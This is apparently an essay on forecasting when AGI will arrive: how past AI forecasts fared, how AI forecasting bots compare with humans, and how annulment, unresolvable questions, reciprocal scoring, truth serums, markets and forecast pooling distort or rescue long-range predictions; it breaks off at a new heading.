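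The overestimates may have little to do with AI. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines. The underestimates of benchmark scores are more relevant, and later studies also found them. Forecasts were not clearly less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that resolved within a year, but two years is short compared with the range of the AGI question.

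### Breakthroughs with a forecast and an outcome

A past breakthrough is useful for comparison only if someone recorded a forecast before it happened and others can check the outcome. Few breakthroughs meet both conditions, and the reason each one is on the list affects what we can learn from it.

The largest set of resolved questions comes from the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. In 2022 the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%, so it came earlier than even the early end of the range in most forecasts. However, the olympiad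 question is among those resolved because AI succeeded so soon. The tournament's question about the date of the first advanced AI remains open.

The tournament's benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they would have been scored whatever happened. Here too, AI did better than most forecasters expected. On MATH, a set of competition problems, experts had given the actual result a 21% chance and superforecasters 9%. On MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, they had given it 25% and 7%.

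Forecasters did better in a survey about AI's progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent expected a score of 40% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of the year, and the best AI reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

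Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Formal validation could take years. If the proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

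Some crowd forecasts have been too early. In 2023, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was January 2026. That date has passed, and the question was still open in late October.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2022 tournament: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | July 2025 | It happened early |
| Scores on MATH and MMLU | 2022 tournament: experts 21–25%, superforecasters 7–9% for the actual results | Higher than most expected | Fixed date |
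| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median 40% | 40.7% | Fixed date |
| FrontierMath, over 90% | Todd in August 2025: 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | It happened early |
| Famous open problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | A company claims it happened early |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus in 2023: January 2026 | Still open in October 2026 | The median date has passed |
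| Hydrogen made with renewable power | 2022 tournament: experts $3.50, superforecasters $4.50 per kg | $7.50 in 2024 | Fixed date |

The last column explains much of the pattern. Some events are on the list because they happened early, which makes forecasters look too late, while weakly general AI is there because its forecast date has passed, which makes them look too early. On the questions with fixed dates, which are the fairest test, forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Forecasts for 2025 were about right in mathematics and too low in some other areas.

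Forecasters were much too optimistic about some other technologies. Besides the cost of hydrogen, the 2022 tournament asked how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Crowds therefore don't generally underestimate new technology, and moving every breakthrough forecast to an earlier date would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the clean energy ones.

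### Have forecasters been too slow about AI?

Todd ranks groups by how well they predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Forecasters made errors on revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average. AI had already reached 53% a year earlier.

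Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old and new trends in case the change didn't last. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. When scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can be low even when progress is rapid. A forecaster can fix both mistakes, and Todd thinks his forecasts were more accurate after he did so at the end of 2025.

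His conclusion seems broadly right but exaggerated, because he was writing in October about several forecasts for the end of December. A forecast that had already been exceeded counted as too low, but one that may turn out too high couldn't count as a mistake until the year was over. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies could still prove too high. Many of the errors also share a cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of unrelated errors would be.

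Aggressive forecasts did well in this period, though not perfectly. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario predicted for two and a half years after its publication would happen three to 13 months late. But the scenario was too low on revenue. It gave the leading AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

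In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their estimates with what had happened about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. By then AI could write the essays, but it could not yet fold laundry or match people at the video game *Angry Birds*. A list that researchers drew up in advance is a better test than a collection of recent surprises, because it also includes milestones that AI has not reached.

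Anyone using recent errors to correct the AGI forecast would also have to assume that forecasters are making similar errors on that question. Most of the underestimates concern software tests and revenue, not robots.

### Who did best, and does it matter for long horizons?

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities to AI's actual results than superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Members of the public did much worse. On average, individual forecasts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

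The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no consistent relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants held about the same views on the risks to humanity by 2100 as the least accurate quarter. A reader therefore can't settle the disagreement about AI by picking the people who did best on questions for 2024. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

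### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems now come close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus compares them with its Pros, forecasters chosen for their excellent records. It measures the gap on each question as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points on average, which means the Pros typically gave the outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the gap in spring 2026 was 1.25 points, or about 1%.

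The spring contest used 99 shared questions, and a difference that small could easily be luck, but nine of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot. Astral Codex Ten reports that in July 2026 Metaculus's forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup. If that was the contest in which two bots took the top places in September, the forecasters underestimated AI again.

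Superforecasters still lead AI on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment points this out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Some researchers have claimed that AI already matches superforecasters, but mostly based on *backtests*, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that information about the outcome can leak in through the model's training or search results with the wrong date. Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know the answer doesn't solve this.

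None of these contests tests forecasts over long horizons. The spring questions covered matters such as Tesla's deliveries in one quarter, and all resolved between January and May 2026. Bots may even learn habits in these contests that hurt their forecasts of breakthroughs. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible when 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolve as no, but over several decades it could make a forecaster too slow to expect something new.

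Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author doubted the forecasts because AI forecasters have done well on elections and wars within the next year, but have not been proven on unusual events further away. His support for such a treaty gave him an obvious motive to reject the forecasts, but he is right that there is little data. To backtest an AI on a question that took ten years to resolve, researchers would need a capable model that had learned nothing about those ten years. Otherwise, they would have to record an AI's forecasts now and wait for the questions to resolve.

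## What happens to the forecast when the question may never resolve?

Recording forecasts and waiting only works if the question eventually resolves. A question can fail to resolve even though the event happens. It can also resolve without the event, as Metaculus's question on general AI will if no such system appears by the end of 2199. Forecasters would still get a score, so even people who doubt that AGI is possible should expect their best result from reporting exactly what they believe. That no longer holds when a question may end without any score.

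### Four ways to end without a score

Vague wording is one reason a question may never resolve. Metaculus asked "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" without defining ignition. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the definition depends on the researchers, their fusion method, and what they count as energy input and output. A laser experiment, for example, can release more energy than the laser light delivers to the fuel but much less than the lasers draw from the grid. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous because annulment did not exist yet, but now lists it as a case for annulment. "AGI" is at least as vague. Even if people agree that it means matching humans at most tasks, they can debate which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out.

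Specific tests avoid this problem, but someone has to run them. The question on weakly general AI requires an AI to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, and that contest no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023, reports that it last took place in 2019, without judges. Until 2018, the finals had four judges, four programs and four humans. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

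An equivalent test would satisfy the question's wording, but nobody has an obvious reason to organise one. Researchers do run easier tests. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to act human, and participants judged it to be the real person 73% of the time. A trader on Manifold objected that this test lasted only five minutes, while the market they were trading required at least two hours.

Metaculus has had trouble resolving a question about the silver medal before. It opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in September 2021 and resolved it as ambiguous a month later, presumably because the contest had ended. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. Another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters and closed with the crowd's forecast at 60%. Metaculus then listed it as waiting for a resolution.

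A source or a platform can also disappear. Metaculus planned to resolve a question about the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022 from a Microsoft report, but that year's report left the figure out. The platform's policy allows an equivalent source, but the administrators found none. On Manifold, the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several related markets deleted their account, and traders then had to discuss whose criteria to use instead. Metaculus is only about a decade old, and the general AI question could need an administrator in 2199.

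Finally, if the event happens, there may be nobody left to score. The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity included a question on human extinction by 2100. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% and reports *q*. They receive a Brier score only if humanity survives, so their expected penalty is 0.9 × q², which is lowest if they report 0%. Very long questions have a milder version of this problem because forecasters may die before they are scored, and no adult forecasting today is likely to be alive at the end of 2199.

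### How annulment bends an honest forecast

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines a strictly proper scoring rule for an event that either happens or doesn't. If the question can also be annulled, in which case the forecast earns nothing, honest reporting may no longer be the forecaster's best strategy.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a qualifying AI system will exist by 2030. If one does, they expect arguments about the criteria to get the question annulled half the time, compared with a tenth of the time if none exists.

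| | Chance | Annulled | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying system by 2030 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| No qualifying system by 2030 | 40% | 4% | 36% |

Only the last column affects their score. If they report *q*, their expected Brier score, counting annulment as zero, is

0.30 × (1 − q)² + 0.36 × q².

The expected score is lowest when q = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.36), or 45%. It is 0.164 at that forecast, compared with 0.178 at the honest 60%. The forecaster does best by stating the probability of the event *given that the question gets a score*.

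In general, let *p* be the forecaster's real probability, *a* the chance of annulment if the event happens, and *b* the chance of annulment if it doesn't. The best report is

q = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

If the two annulment risks, *a* and *b*, are equal, the published forecast *q* equals the forecaster's real belief *p*, even when annulment is likely. If the risks differ, readers can't recover the real belief without knowing both. A published 45% could come from someone who believes 45% and expects no annulment, or someone who believes 60% and thinks annulment is more likely if the answer is yes.

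The distortion can also push forecasts up. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022, and reports that February left it unclear whether they already had. If the question had stayed open, it could only have ended as yes or ambiguous. In the formula, *b* would be 100%, so even someone who thought a yes unlikely should have reported 100%. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous partly for this reason. It also annuls questions that can't practically resolve as no, even when the event has clearly happened, because otherwise experienced users would learn to raise their forecasts on similar questions.

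On a date question, the risk of annulment can make a forecaster's best report earlier. Ben, from the earlier examples, gives the breakthrough a 5% hazard rate. Suppose he also gives the question a 2% chance of annulment each year, for instance because its tests go out of date. The chance that the question is still valid after *t* years is e^(−0.02t), so late breakthroughs are less likely to produce a score than early ones. Multiplying this chance by his probability density for the breakthrough gives a curve proportional to e^(−0.07t), the same shape as for a 7% hazard rate. His best report therefore has a median 9.9 years away instead of 13.9.

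Carla's hazard rate is 1%, so the same 2% risk would shift her median from 69 years to about 23. People who expect a late date therefore have the most to gain from misreporting. It is unknown how many forecasters think this way, and the gain on one question is small. But a crowd's early median could partly reflect doubts that the question will resolve, rather than optimism about AI.

### How a late test moves the date

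Delay in testing has the opposite effect. Suppose Ben's 5% now refers to the arrival of a capable system, and that once one exists, there is a 20% hazard rate of someone running the required test. The average wait for the test is five years. The probability that the system has both arrived and passed within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − [0.20 × e^(−0.05t) − 0.05 × e^(−0.20t)] / 0.15,

which reaches 50% after 19.3 years. Ben's median for the technology is still 13.9 years, but his median for the question is more than five years later. If he also thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will ever run the test, he should put that 30% beyond the upper bound, provided he expects the question to stay open until then. If he expects annulment, he should leave those cases out.

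Metaculus's general AI question avoids much of this delay because its answer is the date of the system's first public description, but someone still has to resolve the question eventually.

Forecasters may pay too little attention to how a question's conditions will be tested. In May 2023, Metaculus's crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called it hard to imagine how any system could meet the question's silver-medal condition that soon, because skilled judges can concentrate on whatever weakness they find. The question was still open more than two years after that date.

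### Rewards that arrive after decades

Forecasters have little reason to work on a question whose answer is decades away, even if it is sure to resolve. They can't learn from their mistakes in time to correct them, and nobody can tell which forecasters were careful.

When a question may never resolve, copying the crowd is an easy way to take part. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) judged that, under the scoring rules of the time, someone who entered the community median on every question could reach Metaculus's top 100 within a few months. They observed that people who forecast this way rarely come back to update, which slows the crowd's response to news. Prizes for relative accuracy discourage people from sharing what they know. One top-ten forecaster said they had written fewer comments after realizing they were better off not sharing.

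Prediction markets have the additional problem of locked-up money. Suppose a share pays one dollar in ten years if an event happens, and its probability is 50%. With safe investments earning 4% a year, the share is worth

0.50 × $1 / 1.04¹⁰ = $0.34

today. A reader who took this price for a probability would be 16 points too low.

Suppose a market will pay out in ten years and money can earn 4% a year elsewhere. To someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance, a "yes" share that pays $1 is worth 34 cents today, and so is a "no" share. Together they are worth 68 cents, but in most markets their prices add up to about a dollar. At 50 cents each, neither is a good investment for that person. Buying "yes" makes sense only for people who put the chance above 0.50 × 1.04¹⁰, or 74%, and buying "no" only for those who put it below 26%. Everyone in between has no reason to buy either, so a wrong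 price can persist for years.

Prices that overstate small probabilities are especially hard to correct. If "yes" costs 5 cents and the true chance is 1%, a trader can buy "no" for 95 cents and expect to gain 4 cents after ten years. The same 95 cents would earn about 46 cents in interest over that period. For a question that ends in 2199, even a guaranteed dollar is worth only about a tenth of a cent today.

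A market can solve much of this by paying interest on traders' stakes. But traders still have to trust that the market will exist when the payment is due, and they still wait decades to find out whether they were right.

### Reciprocal scoring

Several proposals try to reward forecasters before the outcome is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that scores forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. It recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into separate teams, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for threats to humanity because teams would learn how they did "in days, not decades". The paper also recommends asking for an ordinary forecast, which can later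 be checked against an outcome.

If the other team is skilled and does careful research, the best guess of its forecast is whatever careful research suggests. Suppose three people have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all write 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody can gain by departing alone from any of these agreements. But if one of them is known to always do the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too, assuming that everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

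In a more general model, forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. Their best report is

f = (α × T + π × G) / (α + π),

where T is their best guess of the truth, G is their best guess of the group's average, α is how much they care about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The model gives everyone independent and unbiased evidence. T and G are then the same number, so the prize doesn't tempt anyone to misreport.

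Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, gives a forecaster a reason to misreport her view when she expects the other team to disagree. Suppose her own median for AGI is 2045, but she expects the other team to say 2032. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as being right, her best report is (2045 + 9 × 2032)/10, or about 2033. That report hides most of her disagreement, even if she is the only one who has noticed a mistake.

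Karger, Monrad and coauthors reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect each other to be biased. They also discuss a forecaster who has found evidence that the other team may miss, such as an article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The reply works for facts that one person can find and pass on, but it is less convincing for an unusual argument, which the whole team may read and reject.

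Forecasters may also be lazy or collude. The proposed remedies are to have people show their work to teammates, keep team membership anonymous, have judges reward good explanations, and add more teams. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that careful forecasters will copy the mistakes of careless ones if they expect many careless forecasters to take part, so the method depends on choosing good participants who know that the others are good too.

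### What the experiments showed

In June 2021, the first experiment compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on ten questions about the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. After exclusions, 1,284 online participants remained, randomly split into three groups. In one group, the five people who came closest to the outcomes won prizes of $100. In another, the prizes went to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third they went to people drawn at random. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

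Participants gave five numbers per question, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The table shows each group's median error, where zero is the random-prize group's average and lower is better.

| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
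| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the middle forecast, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes, and both beat random prizes. Across all five percentiles combined, scoring on outcomes did somewhat better. This comparison is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so forecasters can improve their score by moving their five numbers closer together, whatever their real uncertainty. The group scored on outcomes gave narrower ranges on most questions, which may explain part of its lead.

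Prizes for only the top five can distort forecasts too. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and another who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins if it happens, which she considers 80% likely. Both scored groups in the experiment had some reason to gamble this way.

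The experiment is good evidence that people forecast more accurately when they are rewarded for predicting skilled forecasters' forecasts than when accuracy isn't rewarded. But its questions resolved within a month, and participants received a link to past data for each one. Such data lead careful people to similar answers, and people forecasting AGI have no comparable data to start from.

For the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, the researchers recruited two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters. The teams estimated American Covid deaths under current policies and under 13 alternatives, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy the government did not adopt, so most of these forecasts can never resolve.

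The teams worked separately and still ranked the policies in similar ways, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. They expected the most from a combination of masks and a stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths that year. But the forecasts without new policies did have an outcome:

| Year | Median forecast of deaths | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
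| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The forecasts were far too low for both years. With three months of 2021 left, the number of deaths that year was already almost three times the median forecast. Reciprocal scoring can't detect such an error. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 317,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned less than one who predicted 110,000.

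The paper defends the method as mainly useful for comparing policies, and the results of some later studies matched parts of the ranking. Bans on gatherings of more than 50 people ranked second to last, and a European study also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. Later studies found stay-at-home orders less effective than the teams had predicted, although the teams were judging a stricter version than most American states adopted.

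Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence than it looks. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters could match a leading scientific paper by finding it and reporting its results, and two teams could agree for the same reason. After the tournament, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of 15% between what they reported and what they believed.

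### Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity used the method for long-range questions and ordinary scoring for questions that would resolve soon. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament also rewarded persuasive arguments. This gave participants a reason to explain their views, which prizes for accuracy alone would not have done.

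Questions that may never resolve need a scoring method that doesn't depend on the outcome, but the main danger of rewarding forecasters for predicting each other is that it can preserve a shared error. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the outcome exposed the error. If they had been rewarded only for predicting each other, a superforecaster who privately thought the chance was 30% would have done best to report about 2%. On questions about AI in 2100, the group could make the same mistake, and no outcome would correct it for the rest of the century.

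Defenders of reciprocal scoring can reply that the realistic alternative is no score, which did worse in the 2021 experiment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat reciprocal scores as a "silver standard" that has to be checked against objective results wherever these exist. That seems right, but a good record on questions about next month would not show whether the group shares a mistaken view of the next 50 years.

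### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian truth serum* is designed to reward honest opinions without penalising minority views. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted, and extra if their predictions are accurate.

Suppose 40% of respondents say that AGI will arrive by 2035, but the geometric mean of their predictions was that 25% would say so. The first part of the score for a "yes" is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the geometric mean for "no" was 75%, the first part of the score for a "no" is ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. So "yes" scores higher even though it is the minority view.

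The serum works because people take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. People who answer "yes" expect more "yes" answers than other respondents do, so each respondent expects their true opinion to be surprisingly common. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Karger and colleagues cite a test in which the serum made answers to online surveys more honest. They also describe a related method, *choice-matching*, which bases part of a respondent's score on how well people who gave the same answer predicted everyone else's.

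The Bayesian truth serum rewards honest answers even when they are mistaken, as they would be if a misleading benchmark had convinced everyone that AGI is near. Prelec and others later developed a way to find the right answer when only a minority knows it, by picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong, so Harrisburg turns out more popular than predicted. Nobody yet knows the date of AGI in this way. A few people may have better evidence, but the method can't reliably distinguish them from a few people who share an unusual mistake.

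### Self-resolving markets

A *self-resolving market* pays traders according to a later price or forecast instead of the outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes a version that uses a series of markets to forecast whether America will have a higher GDP than China in 2100. The market that opens in 2095 pays according to the true answer, and the 2090 market pays according to the 2095 market's final price. The same pattern continues back to the present, so no trader has to wait more than about five years.

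Shorter waits make it easier to correct a wrong price. At 4% interest and a price of 50 cents, people should buy "yes" in a ten-year market only if they put the chance above 74%. If a market instead pays the next market's price when it closes, they should buy only if they expect that price to be above 61 cents for a five-year market, or 52 cents for a one-year market.

Traders can sell early in an ordinary market too, but each link in the chain can magnify the return from a small difference in probability. Someone who thinks the probability should be 52% instead of 50% earns only 4% over five years from an ordinary share, even if the price rises to 52%. They could earn much more by betting that the next market's price will be between 50% and 55%, if others think this unlikely.

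Traders in every link except the last are betting on opinion. If they expect the next group to share a popular mistake, they make money by going along with it. But the next group will have five more years of evidence, which is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, where both teams know only what people know today. A mistaken belief about robots, for example, could lose support as robots improve. Still, only evidence that changes people's minds can correct the mistake, and the last market needs an outcome. If traders expect that market never to open, the earlier prices depend only on expectations about other prices. Astral Codex Ten's author thinks this would mostly reduce trading without biasing the price, but admits that the idea feels "kind of like witchcraft".

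### Short-term indicators

Organisers can keep the original outcome and ask about nearer events that should reveal something about it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using groups of early signs that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other, so that each adds information. In one of their examples, experts nominated three early signs in 2015 for a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040.

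Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and thinks there is a 40% chance that a robot will assemble a complicated model by 2028. If it does, she would raise her forecast for AGI to 65%. If it doesn't, she would lower it to 40%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. The expected squared change is

0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015.

Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), is 0.25, so she expects the answer to the robot question to remove 6% of it. An indicator that would leave her at 50% whatever its outcome would remove none of it, no matter how accurately she could forecast that indicator.

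This method gives real feedback within a few years, and forecasters can't earn a good score by agreeing on a wrong answer to the robot question. Its weak point is the assumed link between that question and AGI. If everyone wrongly believes that a robot that can build a model is close to general intelligence, they can forecast the robot perfectly and still be badly wrong about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had no consistent relationship with their long-run views, so good scores on indicators don't show who is right about how those indicators relate to AGI.

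The defence of indicators is that they at least make forecasters say in advance how each result would change their forecast. After 2028, others can check whether the forecaster moved to 65% or 40% as stated, or stayed at 50%. Using several indicators also reduces the error if one of them is wrongly linked to the breakthrough, but not if all the links rest on the same theory of how AI will develop.

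### Resolution councils

A *resolution council* is a group of people who decide whether the event has happened when the criteria don't settle it. The general AI question has a committee of three for this, and LEAP's definition of AGI gives a similar role to a majority of its panel. A council can keep a question from being annulled over a vague word and can accept other evidence when nobody has run the required test.

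Forecasters then have to predict the council as well as the technology. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of a qualifying system by 2030. They expect the council to recognise such a system 70% of the time, and to accept an inadequate one 5% of the time if none qualifies. They should report 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5%, or 44%, even though the question cannot be annulled. This is a correct forecast of the resolution, but readers interested in the technology may mistake the lower figure for doubt about AI.

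A majority vote helps most when the members make different mistakes. If three members are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors. Three AI experts who learned the same definition of intelligence could all agree on a wrong verdict, and the forecasters who predicted that verdict would get the best scores.

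The case for councils is that someone always has to interpret the criteria, and a named group with a voting rule is more predictable than an improvised decision. Council members who disagree about AI would be less likely to all make the same mistake. A council also needs a rule for replacing members, because a question that stays open until 2199 will outlast everyone who could serve today.

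## How should the spread among forecasters be read?

Until Metaculus's general AI question resolves, readers can't check the crowd's date against an outcome. They can examine only the spread of the forecasts, and the published range combines two kinds of spread. In October 2026, Metaculus showed quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036, eight and a half years apart. Part of that width is *within-forecaster uncertainty*, the width of each person's own distribution. The rest is *between-forecaster disagreement*, how far apart different people's distributions lie. Forecasters who all submit the same wide distribution can produce the same quartiles as forecasters who are each nearly certain of a different year.

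### Splitting the variance

For a linear pool, the two parts add up exactly. Suppose we pick one of the forecasters at random and then draw a date T from that person's distribution. A date drawn this way follows the pooled curve. If forecaster *i* has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the average of all the means, then for a date drawn from forecaster *i*

E[(T − μ)²] = E[(T − μᵢ)²] + 2(μᵢ − μ) × E[T − μᵢ] + (μᵢ − μ)².

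The first term is σᵢ². The middle term is zero, because dates drawn from forecaster *i* average μᵢ. Averaging over all the forecasters gives

variance of the pool = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ)².

The first part is uncertainty and the second is disagreement. For a constant hazard rate, the standard deviation equals the mean wait, so the split for Anna, Ben and Carla is easy to calculate:

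| | Mean wait (years) | Own variance | Squared distance from the average mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 25 | 1,344 |
| Ben | 20 | 400 | 469 |
| Carla | 100 | 10,000 | 3,403 |
| Average | 41.7 | 3,475 | 1,739 |

The pool's variance is 5,214 squared years, of which 3,475 comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 1,739 from their disagreement. Variance gives so much weight to very late dates that Carla's own uncertainty alone supplies 64% of the total. This is why disagreement supplies only a third, even though the three forecasters' medians run from 3.5 to 69 years.

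Individual uncertainty also dominates in economic forecasting. In the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, about 60 respondents each quarter assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe (2024) finds that the individual variances account for 73% of the total variance in forecasts one year ahead.

When a crowd consists of two camps, disagreement has a simple formula, which Knüppel and Krüger (2022), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, use for their basic example. If one camp has a share *w* of the weight, disagreement is

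w × (1 − w) × (difference between the two means)².

Suppose one camp expects a breakthrough in 10 years on average and the other in 40. If the camps are equal in size, the variance due to their disagreement is 0.25 × 900 = 225 squared years, which is a standard deviation of 15 years. If the second camp shrinks to a tenth of the weight, the standard deviation falls to 9 years, even though the camps are still 30 years apart.

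The variance can't be calculated for the real AGI question, because some of the probability lies beyond the year 2199 and some of that may stand for "never". A split of the probability for one fixed date avoids this problem. If forecaster *i* gives the event a probability pᵢ by that date and the average is p, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)².

Anna, Ben and Carla give probabilities of 86%, 39% and 10% for a breakthrough within ten years. Averaging their forecasts with equal weight gives a total variance of 0.248 for whether the breakthrough happens. The forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 0.147 of this on average, and disagreement among them accounts for the other 0.100, or 41% of the total.

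Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the same kind of split holds for a large family of scores, including the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score. He also shows that the pool's score beats the average score of its members by exactly the amount of disagreement, whatever happens. In the example, the Brier score of the average probability, 45%, will be 0.100 better than the three forecasters' average score, whether or not the breakthrough comes within ten years.

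Disagreement widens the pooled curve and improves its score. If all the members judge their own uncertainty correctly, the pool is underconfident by twice the disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger suggest removing the disagreement by shifting everyone's curve to the same mean before averaging. That may suit inflation forecasts, but it works badly for Anna, Ben and Carla, because Carla's curve would move 58 years earlier, putting 44% of her probability before today. The three also disagree so strongly about the same evidence that they can't all be judging their uncertainty correctly.

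### What the quartiles are not

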